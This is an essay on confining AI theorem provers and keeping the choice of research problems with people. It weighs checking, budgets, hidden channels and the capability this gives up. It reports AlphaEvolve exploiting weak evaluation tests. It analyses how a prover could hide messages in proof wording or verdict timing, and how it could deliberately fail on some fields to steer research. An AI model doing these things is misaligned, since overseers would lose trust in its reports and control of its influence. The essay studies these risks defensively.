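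A budget should cover each attempt and the whole run. Dong and Ma limited each Lean proof to 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces), 200 seconds of checking and 15 gigabytes of memory. The project behind *Formal Conjectures* spent up to $100 per problem on AlphaProof Nexus, a later system. With AlphaEvolve, a time limit for each program is not enough, because the total computing time also grows with the number of programs it writes. The prover should have no access to the software that tracks resource use, and only a person should be able to extend the limit. If the other barriers hold, these measures prevent the outcome in Bostrom's story, in which a machine keeps taking more resources to prove one theorem.

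The checker must compare the proof with the copy of the statement that people kept, in case the prover has changed the version it returns. It should also list every axiom the proof uses, because a prover could add the conclusion as an axiom. The kernel can have faults too, which is a good reason to use a second checking program that other people wrote. *Formal Conjectures*, for example, mentions an exploit in Lean that its developers have since fixed.

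AlphaEvolve's evaluation function is a much weaker check than a kernel. Besides the trick with "length", AlphaEvolve has exploited tests that checked a condition such as positivity at only some points, as Georgiev and colleagues report. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the test checks it only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals 0 at each of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models, so a test should avoid relying on a language model's judgment. A laboratory can use a fast, rough test to guide the search, but a separate exact test should decide whether to accept the final object.

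Mechanical checking isn't always possible. For a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found constructions in three, four and five dimensions. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote proofs about the sizes of these constructions in ordinary mathematical language. AlphaProof could turn a proof for three dimensions into Lean, but the proof for four dimensions used elliptic curves and was too difficult for it, so the mathematicians checked that one by hand. A laboratory that accepts only proofs checked by a kernel would have to set such a result aside until somebody formalised it.

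## Using the answer and choosing the next problem

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof had inspired further research by August, including five papers. One disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, and another concerns how quickly a computer can find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. There is no sign that the model meant to steer anyone toward these problems, but some of the mathematicians would probably have worked on something else if it had not found the disproof.

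People use the last answer to choose the next problem, so an AI prover can influence which problems they work on without choosing any itself. Both the content of its answers and the pattern of which questions it answers can affect their choices.

### How much an answer can carry

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N options carries at most log₂(N) bits, so the number of possible outputs limits how much a system could communicate. The table is an illustration that uses a list of 4,000 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its agents a list of that size for a release in October 2026.

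| Output | Number of possibilities | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict of proved, refuted or gave up | 3 | About 1.6 bits |
| One problem picked from 4,000 | 4,000 | About 12 bits |
| A full ranking of 4,000 problems | 4,000 × 3,999 × … × 1 | About 42,000 bits |
| A free-form proof of 10,000 characters | 95 for each character | About 66,000 bits |

The figure for the proof is too high, because it assumes that any of 95 keyboard characters can go in any position, and most such strings are nonsense. But the writer of a valid proof still has a lot of freedom. If each of 200 sentences has two equally good wordings, the choices of wording can carry 200 bits, enough for a hidden message of 25 characters.

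These numbers are upper limits, not evidence that any prover is signalling. They show only how many alternatives a prover with bad aims could choose from. If a kernel checks the answers, a verdict can carry even less information, because a prover that has settled a question can only return the true answer or withhold it, and that choice carries at most one bit.

Timing can raise the limit again. If a run lasts up to 72 hours and operators see the verdict as soon as it arrives, the 3 × 72 = 216 combinations of verdict and hour can carry about 7.8 bits. Operators can prevent this by releasing every verdict at the end of the 72 hours, much as Alice controls the timing of answers in Yudkowsky's dialogue, but they then wait three days for an answer that the prover may have found in ten minutes.

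The number of bits in an output is a poor guide to how much it matters. Picking one problem from 4,000 takes only 12 bits but can determine what a research group does for a year. Most of the bits in a proof specify wording that makes no difference.

### Drift through selective success

A prover can also change which problems people choose by solving more in some fields than in others. Suppose people pose 50 problems in combinatorics and 50 in algebraic geometry, and the prover solves 60 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. That is 30 problems in combinatorics and an average of 2.5 in algebraic geometry. If people then divide the next 100 problems between the fields in proportion to these successes, combinatorics gets 30/32.5 of them, or about 92.

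If the success rates stay the same, combinatorics gets more than 99 per cent of the problems in the round after that, although nobody has decided that it is more important. Each round multiplies the ratio between the two fields by 60/5, or 12. Smaller differences in success rate have the same effect more slowly. With rates of 60 and 50 per cent, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, and after ten rounds the first field has 86 per cent of the problems.

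Few mathematicians would follow such a strict rule, but they have good reasons to work in areas where the prover works well, since they can get results and publish papers there. The Leiden Declaration also warns that what is feasible with AI may come to determine the research agenda.

The uneven success may have an innocent explanation. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* quotes Senén Barro, who directs a centre for research on intelligent technologies at the University of Santiago de Compostela. He said that machines generally solve well-defined problems whose proofs have something in common with proofs they have already learned from. A prover will do better in a field with many such problems, and a Lean prover will also do better in one that Mathlib covers well.

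Now suppose another prover could solve 30 problems in each field but would better achieve its aim if people abandoned algebraic geometry. It returns all 30 proofs in combinatorics and two or three in algebraic geometry, and reports that it gave up on the rest. Its record looks the same as the innocent prover's. No analysis of the verdicts alone can tell the two provers apart, because a kernel that certifies proofs can't certify that a prover tried its best and failed.

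A laboratory could also learn a little by running another company's model on the problems its prover failed to solve. Soon after OpenAI announced ten new results in August, Levent Alpöge said that Claude Fable, a model from his own company, had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours. *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Fable worked with a generic prompt and no internet access. If a second model quickly solves 25 of the algebraic geometry problems, someone should read the first prover's logs, though the second model may just be better at algebraic geometry. If both models fail, they may have the same gaps because they learned from similar data.

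Combinatorics gets 92 per cent of the next round whichever explanation is right, so it makes sense to limit the feedback without waiting for proof of bad intent.

### The failures missing from "Ten advances"

OpenAI's August announcement shows why a laboratory needs to report its failures. OpenAI presented "a selection of ten results" by an internal version of its model Astra, in subjects ranging from sphere packing to quantum complexity. It said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. It published manuscripts, Lean proofs and the model's narration of its thinking, but not the number of problems Astra had tried.

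OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company "did try other major problems without success" and that it hadn't spent a lot on each, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Barro compared the announcement to a lottery winner who mentions the price of the winning ticket but not the prices of the others.

Suppose every attempt cost $200. If Astra tried only the ten problems it solved, each success cost $200. If it also failed on 90 others, each success cost $2,000, and if it failed on 990, each cost $20,000. The published figure is consistent with all three cases. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much human work went into selecting the problems.

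The omission also affects what people work on next. Algebraic geometry, for example, is not among the eight areas that OpenAI listed. A mathematician in that field can't tell whether Astra failed on 50 of its problems or OpenAI never tried any. Human effort may be especially valuable there if Astra failed, but if OpenAI never tried, the field may have many problems that Astra could solve in an afternoon.

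The way a company describes its successes can have a similar influence. OpenAI first said that all ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that experts then found that two of the most exciting proofs relied on ideas from recent papers. OpenAI changed its wording. One of those proofs constructed a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of the earlier papers, had been trying since 2019 to make the proof's strategy work. A student who believed the original announcement might have concluded that people were stuck and that the subject was best left to AI.

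OpenAI had been more open in February. It ran a model on all ten First Proof problems, which outside mathematicians had set, and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), so anyone could compare the successes with the failures.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is for people to choose a list of problems before they see any answers. Harvey wants the next test of Astra to use a set of open problems that everyone has committed to in advance, "where every failure counts". First Proof works roughly this way. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right in the second round, in June.

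If people fill each new queue in proportion to the last set of successes, a fixed queue only delays the drift. They also need to reserve some places that don't depend on success. In the earlier illustration, suppose they split half of each round equally between the two fields and allot the other half by results. The share of combinatorics then settles at about 74 per cent instead of approaching 100.

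This reduces the number of problems solved. The prover solves about 45 out of 100 when 74 per cent of the problems are in combinatorics, and nearly 60 when almost all of them are. A queue can also become out of date. If the first answer refutes a conjecture, twenty later questions that assume it may be pointless. People can remove such questions, provided that they record the reason and take the replacements from a reserve list they wrote at the start.

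Another remedy is to publish failures. AGMAI, an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI, based the advice in its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group asks companies that release many results at once to state how many problems of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve, and how they chose the problems.

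OpenAI drew on this advice for its October release and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing statistics on the number of attempted problems, but it didn't identify the ones its model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland thinks it should, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The same article reports that some mathematicians suspect that the model, not anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. A record of where each problem came from would settle this, and without one an outsider can't tell whether people selected the problems at all.

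Publishing failures makes drift visible but doesn't prevent it, and it may discourage people from working on a problem that AI has failed to solve. That would be a mistake if the prover had spent only ten minutes on it, so each published failure should include the exact statement the prover tried to prove and the time and compute it used. Companies may also be reluctant to show competitors where their models are weak.

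A laboratory can also keep the prover's commentary away from the people who choose the next problem. They would see only the statement and the verdict, while a different group would read the proof and any explanation. The prover then could not influence the choice by describing one approach as promising or one field as exhausted.

This caution also applies to commentary on a proof that a kernel has accepted, because the kernel doesn't check the explanation. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who read only the paper would still have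 studied an argument that the kernel had never checked.

One drawback of having a separate committee choose the next problem is that the people who understand a proof are often the best judges of what to ask next. Marc Lackenby could generalise the result about finite groups because he had studied the system's argument closely enough to repair it. A small research group may also have nobody to spare for a committee.

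An easier version is for the same people to write down their next choice, read the commentary, and then choose again, keeping separate lists of their first and second choices. A good explanation ought to change some minds, so a change of mind is no sign of manipulation. But if the second list moves towards the same topic round after round, they will at least know how much the commentary affects them.

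The most drastic remedy is to show people only a checked verdict on each problem ("proved", "refuted" or "gave up"), much as in Alice's final design. This removes nearly all of the capacity in the table, including the capacity to hide messages in the wording of a proof. It does not reduce drift, because people in the illustration respond only to the number of successes. A laboratory that returns only verdicts therefore still needs a fixed queue or reserved places.

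A verdict is also worth little without a check of the proof. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is keeping its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders have only the company's claim, which is much weaker evidence than a verdict from a kernel.

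### What a bare verdict discards

Many mathematicians would reject bare verdicts because they want to know why a theorem is true. AGMAI calls human understanding of mathematics "of paramount importance". In September, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies could shut down lines of inquiry too early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it, according to Hindustan Times. A bare verdict seems especially likely to shut down inquiry in this way, since it settles the question without revealing any technique the prover found.

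Martin Hairer, one of the signatories, told the newspaper that a problem's importance becomes clear only later, from the research it leads to and what its proof reveals about other questions. The five papers that followed the unit distance disproof are a good example. Mathematicians might have written one or two of them knowing only that the conjecture was false, but they probably wouldn't have written all five without the construction that disproved it.

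Having the whole proof doesn't guarantee understanding either. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of one of Astra's ten results in 2016, and Astra's proof begins where his paper stopped. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Yuen wrote that he could perhaps check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would think to try that approach. He called the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque".

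Somebody has to explain such a proof, but it need not be the person who picks the next problem. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October concluded that turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics is an important contribution in its own right. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit for it. A laboratory could therefore give the people choosing problems a verdict and pass the proof to a separate group of readers, who would publish their own explanation after the next queue of problems is fixed. Their explanation would still contain the prover's main ideas, but a message hidden in the prover's choice of words or names probably wouldn't survive the rewriting.

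For most pure mathematics, this seems better than throwing the proof away. A hidden influence on which graphs people study would do little harm, while discarding the proof would certainly lose a lot of understanding. The case for keeping only the verdict is stronger when people might use the ideas in a proof to build something dangerous, as they might when designing an AI system, especially if the prover is a general-purpose model that has already gone beyond its instructions.

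Even there, a verdict is useful only for some questions. If people have written a program and want to know whether it can ever leak a password, "proved" may be all they need, because they already have the program. If they ask whether a secure program exists and the verdict is "proved", they still have no program to run. They would have to ask the machine for one, and its code could contain far more than 1.6 bits of information.

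## Measuring the capability given up

If people keep the choice of problems, a fast prover may have to wait for them. Suppose people spend a share s of a research project on choosing and stating problems, and the rest of the time goes into proofs. If an AI makes the proofs k times as fast and people choose at their old pace, the project takes s + (1 − s)/k of its original time. The total speed-up is therefore

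1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. For example, suppose a 100-day project consists of 20 days of choosing problems and 80 days of proving results. A prover that is 100 times as fast cuts the 80 days to 0.8, so the whole project takes 20.8 days and is about 4.8 times as fast.

| Share of the work that people keep | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Upper limit |
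|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| s = 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| s = 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If people spend a share s of their work choosing theorems, even an instant prover can't speed up the whole by more than a factor of 1/s. Bob makes this point in Yudkowsky's dialogue about the proving machine when he says that most of MIRI's work is thinking up the theorems. If that share is 0.9, a prover 100 times as fast saves about one year in ten. Bob doesn't measure the share, and measuring it would be difficult because mathematicians often find the right question while trying to prove something else.

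To measure the capability given up, we have to compare these figures with the speed-up if the machine chose the problems too. If it chose 100 times as fast as people and equally well, the speed-up would be the full 100. At s = 0.05, the work would then be about 6 times slower with people choosing than with the machine choosing.

But the machine may choose badly. If only one in ten of its results is worth having, useful output rises tenfold, less than the 16.8-fold rise when people choose the problems. Somebody also has to judge which results are worth having. If judging a result takes a person as long as choosing a problem, machine choice needs 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 of the original time per result, compared with 0.0595 for human choice, so it saves no time even if every result is good.

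The formula also assumes that the prover runs out of problems to try. Mathematicians have already posed thousands of unsolved problems, and a prover can try these without waiting for people to pose new ones. As long as some of the remaining problems are worth solving and within the prover's ability, the restriction causes very little delay.

### What the backlog of human questions yields

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is the largest attempt so far to work through such a backlog. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to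 find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and a claimed answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. The release contains about one family for every 11 problems, which is only a rough success rate because a family can contain several results.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae later credited outside experts. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science, so no kernel has checked the majority of them.

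Independent review has been slow and partial. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof. By late November, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae also reports that other papers needed corrections for faults that had invalidated their conclusions. These are experts' impressions of parts of the release, so they don't provide an error rate for the whole.

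Some of the papers are also very hard to use. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". But Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

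The release supports the claim that human questions still yield a lot, but only if people posed the problems in it. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed a few of them, and OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. The ten results that OpenAI announced in August are firmer evidence because they concern open problems that mathematicians had known about for years.

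People have also left many open questions in their papers. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system in which language models read papers, extract explicitly stated open problems, and try to solve them. For 1,600 problems from one collection of papers on combinatorics and algorithms, the system classed 250 of the outcomes as promising and 90 as solved. For 420 problems from papers for STOC 2026, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, it classed only four as solved. The system's four collections contain 3,800 problems and 214 solutions, but some problems may be repeated or misstated, and the system used different models and amounts of effort.

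Provers do much worse on problems that experts have selected for difficulty. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved an average of 14 per cent, and the other six set-ups each solved less than 8 per cent. These rates depend on evaluators' judgments because there are no known solutions to check the answers against. Similarly, Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

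These low scores suggest that the restriction takes away little capability in fields with a long list of precise questions. The difficulty of the proofs holds up progress on the selected problems. A machine that could choose its own problems would find other things to prove, but would be no better at proving the results people already want. Buzzard's thirty manuscripts are a reason for some caution, since a long list of human questions may contain far fewer that anyone still cares about.

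### Questions from unpublished research

In *First Proof*, the mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) test AI on ten questions that had recently come up in their own work. They had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less but had not put the answers online, so a model could not succeed by finding the solution in the literature. They first tried about 20 candidate questions on existing models and dropped any for which the models found an earlier answer they had missed. In February they published the ten with encrypted answers, which they unlocked about a week later.

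Anyone could take part in this first round, and nobody formally graded the answers. AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard FAS. OpenAI believed that at least five of its own attempts were probably correct, after withdrawing its claim to a sixth. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. The round therefore showed that AI could help answer such questions, but not how well it did alone.

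The organisers ran the second round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems a single attempt at ten new problems, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. About 30 experts refereed the anonymous answers, and each answer received two or three reports. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that passed. On two others, the best attempt needed major repairs, and on the remaining problem, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

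A third round followed in the autumn. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a system that coordinates calls to existing models, scored nine out of ten and GPT-6 Astra scored seven. Three other systems scored four, three and zero. The rounds used different problems and rules, so the scores don't form a trend.

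First Proof measures the part of research left to AI when people choose the problems. Most of the first-round questions were lemmas from larger projects, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that identifying such a lemma as crucial takes significant effort. The questions therefore already reflected valuable human judgment, and the test doesn't show whether any AI system could have identified the lemmas itself.

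Nobody has a comparable score for the ability that the arrangement gives up. The organisers wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. They noticed that systems tended to do best on problems similar to published results. Three of the four systems solved a discrete geometry problem by adapting the proof of a related result that the problem's contributor had already published. An AI that chose problems it expected to solve would probably choose many like that one.

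### Human redirection in two case studies

According to two detailed accounts of research with AI, people got the work past a dead end. If people are much better at this than machines, keeping the choice of problems with them gives up little capability and may even help.

In *Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery*, Xia, Gomes and colleagues (2026) worked on Latin squares, which are n-by-n grids in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and once in every column. Scientists use these grids to lay out field trials, and they like the symbols to be evenly spread. One can measure this by counting how many columns apart each symbol is in two rows and adding up these distances. In a perfectly balanced square, the total is n(n + 1)/3 for every pair of rows.

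The project began as a search for an algebraic recipe for perfectly balanced squares. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 ran a solver and an algebra program but found no general pattern, and at n = 18 the solver found nothing within an hour. For n = 4, 7, 10, 13 and so on, perfect balance is impossible because n(n + 1)/3 isn't a whole number. The human researcher then changed the question to how small the imbalance can be for these values of n.

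The agent answered the new question in about an hour. For n = 13 the ideal distance is 60⅔, so each of the 78 pairs of rows must miss it by at least ⅓, which gives a total imbalance of at least 26. But the best square the agent could find had an imbalance of 69.3. The agent noticed that every distance in it was even, which is true of all Latin squares. A distance can therefore be 60 or 62 but never 61. Since the distances must average 60⅔, the imbalance is smallest when 52 pairs are at 60 and 26 are at 62. It is then 52 × ⅔ + 26 × 1⅓ = 69⅓, which matches the agent's best square. The general bound is 4n(n − 1)/9, and Lean accepted a proof of it.

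Xia and colleagues conclude that without human steering the research would have stayed at the dead end, because the agent never proposed the new question. This is weak evidence, since the researcher replaced the agent's assigned goal before the agent had to come up with another. Xia and colleagues report no control run in which the agent had to find the next question alone. Researchers are also more likely to write up a change of direction that worked than one that led nowhere.

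A better test would restart the saved session twenty times from just before the change and ask the agent each time what to study next. Mathematicians could then compare its suggestions with human ones without knowing which were which. There is some reason to expect poor suggestions from models of that generation. When the team asked four leading models to review a draft proof, one review caught a real error but also confidently recommended a construction whose imbalance was supposed to grow like n²·⁵. In tests it grew like n³·⁶. However, mathematicians also make confident suggestions that fail.

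The second case comes from homogenization theory, which replaces a material with a fine repeating structure with a uniform one that behaves almost the same way. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* describes how a system called AIM first worked on such a problem alone and left a substantial gap. People then split the problem into six parts and did two by hand. For one of the other four, they suggested three mathematical tools without knowing whether any would help, and AIM used one to complete the proof. By the final theorem, the error of the uniform model shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the size of the repeating cell, so making the cells 100 times smaller makes the guaranteed limit on the error 10 times smaller.

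AIM's solo attempt makes this comparison a little better than the one for Latin squares. But the second attempt also had more runs and a lot of human mathematics, so the difference between the attempts doesn't isolate the value of redirection. People also never changed the question. They set subgoals, which the prover normally chooses when people select the problem, and AIM contributed even to those. It had proposed the property in the sixth part but couldn't prove it, and people recognised that the proof depended on that property.

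Liu describes a case with a clearer comparison. Pharos, a team of AI agents based on GPT-6 Astra, looked for a new algebraic proof of a result that implies the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry. It took 19 hours and 57 minutes without help. With hints from experts at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, about 42 per cent less time. The hints weren't needed for success, and with only one run of each kind, some of the time saved could be luck. People still made the choice that matters most here, which was to look for a new proof of something mathematicians already knew to be true.

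None of these cases compares a person's choice of the next problem with a machine's choice made at the same point.

### How well models judge what is interesting

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine judgments of mathematical problems. The study collected 822 judgments from 111 people. Sixty-three volunteers from an online platform each rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. These problems came from American school competitions or were altered versions of them that the researchers wrote by hand. The other 48 participants, contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, each judged four olympiad problems. Twelve language models did the same tasks.

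Models predicted the online group's average ratings fairly well, with R² (the share of the variation in those ratings that a model's ratings account for) ranging from about 0.48 to 0.78. When Mishra and colleagues split the people into two halves and compared them with each other, R² was 0.71. The best models therefore predicted average human interest about as well as another group of people would.

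The models were worse at reproducing the spread of opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, ratings on the 100-point scale would have to move to turn one set into another. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human group, 12.4 between the human ratings and those of Mistral 7B, a small model, and 21.2 between the human ratings and those of GPT-5. GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than Mistral 7B, so greater mathematical skill did not come with closer agreement with human opinion here. The models also missed much of the variety in people's reasons. The olympiad contestants disagreed widely about how much elegance and other qualities matter, but most models gave nearly the same answer in all 50 samples.

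This is weak evidence about research. The online group rated only 18 problems, including two meant to catch careless answers. Neither group consisted of research mathematicians, and the models date from 2025. A competition problem can be interesting simply as a puzzle, but how interesting a research question is depends a lot on what its answer would lead to.

The study is more informative about safety. A model that predicts people's average ratings contains a model of humans of the kind that worries Kumar and Garrabrant, since it can predict which proposals a panel will like. It can do this without being good at finding fruitful questions.

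Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compares AI-written accounts of 11 research problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. Software trained on other papers scored each text for several features, such as how much it raises questions for later research. The AI accounts scored 1.09 standard deviations lower than the human papers on follow-up questions and 1.18 lower on explaining methods, but 1.01 higher on claims to have settled the problem. The estimate for follow-up questions is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.39 to 1.90.

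The scores describe the wording of published texts, so they don't show that the models were unable to raise good questions. A model asked for a solution is unlikely to add a list of new problems. But if provers write like this, people have to do more of the work of finding the next question, which increases their share s in the formula. A laboratory worried about the prover's influence might accept the extra work.

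### Scoring theorems without asking anyone

A machine might be able to select theorems without predicting anybody's opinion. One method would be to score a theorem by how often it helps to prove random statements:

1. A program generates 10,000 random statements in a formal language.
2. A prover tries each statement with a fixed amount of computing.
3. The prover tries them all again, and this time it may also use the theorem under test.
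4. The theorem's score is the number of extra statements that the prover can now prove.

If the prover succeeds on 3,000 statements without the theorem and 3,060 with it, the score is 60. Unlike a count of uses in existing proofs, this score doesn't depend on what people have chosen to prove. Anyone could also check the machine's selection mechanically by repeating the calculation, which isn't possible when the selection rests on taste.

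The score would often differ from mathematicians' judgments. The rule a + b = b + a would score extremely high, because many random formulas contain sums. Fermat's last theorem would score close to zero, because a random statement almost never depends on it. Mathematicians value that theorem largely for the ideas that went into its proof, which the score does not measure.

The choice of formal language also matters. Random statements in the bare language of set theory would mostly be trivial or meaningless to a mathematician. Statements that use Mathlib's definitions would look more like ordinary mathematics, but people wrote those definitions because they found them useful. The statements would therefore reflect some human preferences, though the machine still wouldn't need to predict how anyone will react to its choices.

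The score is also limited as a guide to research because it works only for theorems that somebody has already proved. Suppose we used it on a conjecture by letting the prover assume that the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, it contradicts the other facts, and anything follows from a contradiction. A prover that found the contradiction could prove all 10,000 statements, so the false conjecture would get the highest possible score. The score can therefore help sort finished results, but a machine can't rely on it to choose which open problem to try next.

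### What theory-building loses

The restriction probably gives up the most capability in theory-building, where mathematicians develop new definitions and ways of thinking before they know exactly what they will prove. Abouzaid and colleagues give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman proved. William Thurston first had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics for how they change. A prover given only the conjecture a century ago would have had to do all of this work itself.

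Mathematicians disagree about whether AI can build theories. The First Proof organisers treat this as a separate ability that their tests don't measure, and *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) lists generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for future work. More optimistic mathematicians can point to the Riemann Hypothesis, where Claude's advances went beyond what Alpöge had mastered. In the second round of First Proof, one system solved a problem about random equations in a new way that impressed the referees. The agent in the Latin square project introduced a new object, the "near-perfect permutation", to show that its bound could be reached in every case it tried up to n = 52.

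These examples show that AI can find new arguments and make small definitions, but not yet that it can build a framework that other people go on to use, which is what Thurston and Hamilton did. The Riemann proof may contain such a framework, but nobody will know until people understand the proof.

When people choose the problems, a prover can still invent a theory on the way to a stated goal, but it has reason to develop that theory only as far as the current proof needs. If operators also restore the original network after each run, as they would in a carefully confined search, the prover can't carry its ideas over to the next problem. The theory then spreads only if people read the proof and use its ideas themselves.

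People can recover some of this loss by setting the development of theory as a problem in itself. For example, they could give the prover 50 proofs from one field and ask for new definitions that minimize the combined length of the proofs and definitions. A computer can check the new proofs and measure their length. In a tougher test, people would add the definitions to a library and check whether a prover then solves more problems from a separate list they had written beforehand. People still choose the aim in both tests, but the tests reward only the kinds of usefulness that someone thought to measure.

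Fields with agreed definitions and long lists of open questions, such as combinatorics and number theory, should therefore lose the least. New fields should lose more, because much of their work is finding out what to ask. This is true of much of the theory of AI alignment. Bob made this complaint about the proving machine, and the same problem limits the value of Hubinger's STEM AI.

### Whether the cost grows as machine taste improves

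The capability given up can grow even if machines get no better at choosing problems. At s = 0.05, raising the prover's speed from k = 100 to k = 1,000 increases the speed-up under human choice only from 16.8 to 19.6. If the machine chose as well as people do, its speed-up would rise from 100 to 1,000, so the capability given up would grow from a factor of about 6 to a factor of about 51. A faster prover can also make up for more bad choices. The share of the machine's results that must be worth having for its useful output to overtake human choice falls from 17 per cent at k = 100 to 2 per cent at k = 1,000.

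Those percentages assume that sorting the good results from the bad takes no time. If people have to do the sorting, a machine that produces 98 useless theorems for every two good ones is of little use to them, however fast it works. Better machine taste would help mainly by letting people skip the sorting. They would then rely on the machine's choices without checking them, and if its taste came from learning what people like, even a check would be weak evidence that the choices were good. So as machine taste improves, people will lose more by keeping the choice of problems, but the safety reason for keeping it may also get stronger.

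A laboratory can roughly estimate how much capability it gives up by recording how often its prover is idle while people decide what it should do next. If the queue always contains good problems, human choice isn't slowing the prover down, and letting a machine choose would help only if it chose better problems than those already in the queue.

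## Keeping the arrangement under competition

If an AI prover sits idle while people decide what it should work on next, the laboratory running it has a reason to let it choose for itself. That reason is stronger if a rival laboratory already lets its prover choose. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of pressure destabilizes any plan to keep AI from acting on its own.

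### Tools and agents

Gwern takes the distinction between tools and agents from Holden Karnofsky. A tool works out which action would score best and shows the result to a person, while an agent goes on to take the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. When people choose the problems, a prover may act like an agent during its search, but it can't start work on a new question.

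Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law to calculate the maximum speed-up when people keep part of the work. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. Removing the person may then be worthwhile even if the software that replaces them is worse in other ways.

He uses "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, to illustrate how the human share of the work can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games, and people now mainly prepare openings. Chess players could tell that their choices were doing harm because they lost games. Choosing mathematical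 problems produces no such clear result, so a laboratory could hand the choice to AI too early, or leave it with people too long, without noticing.

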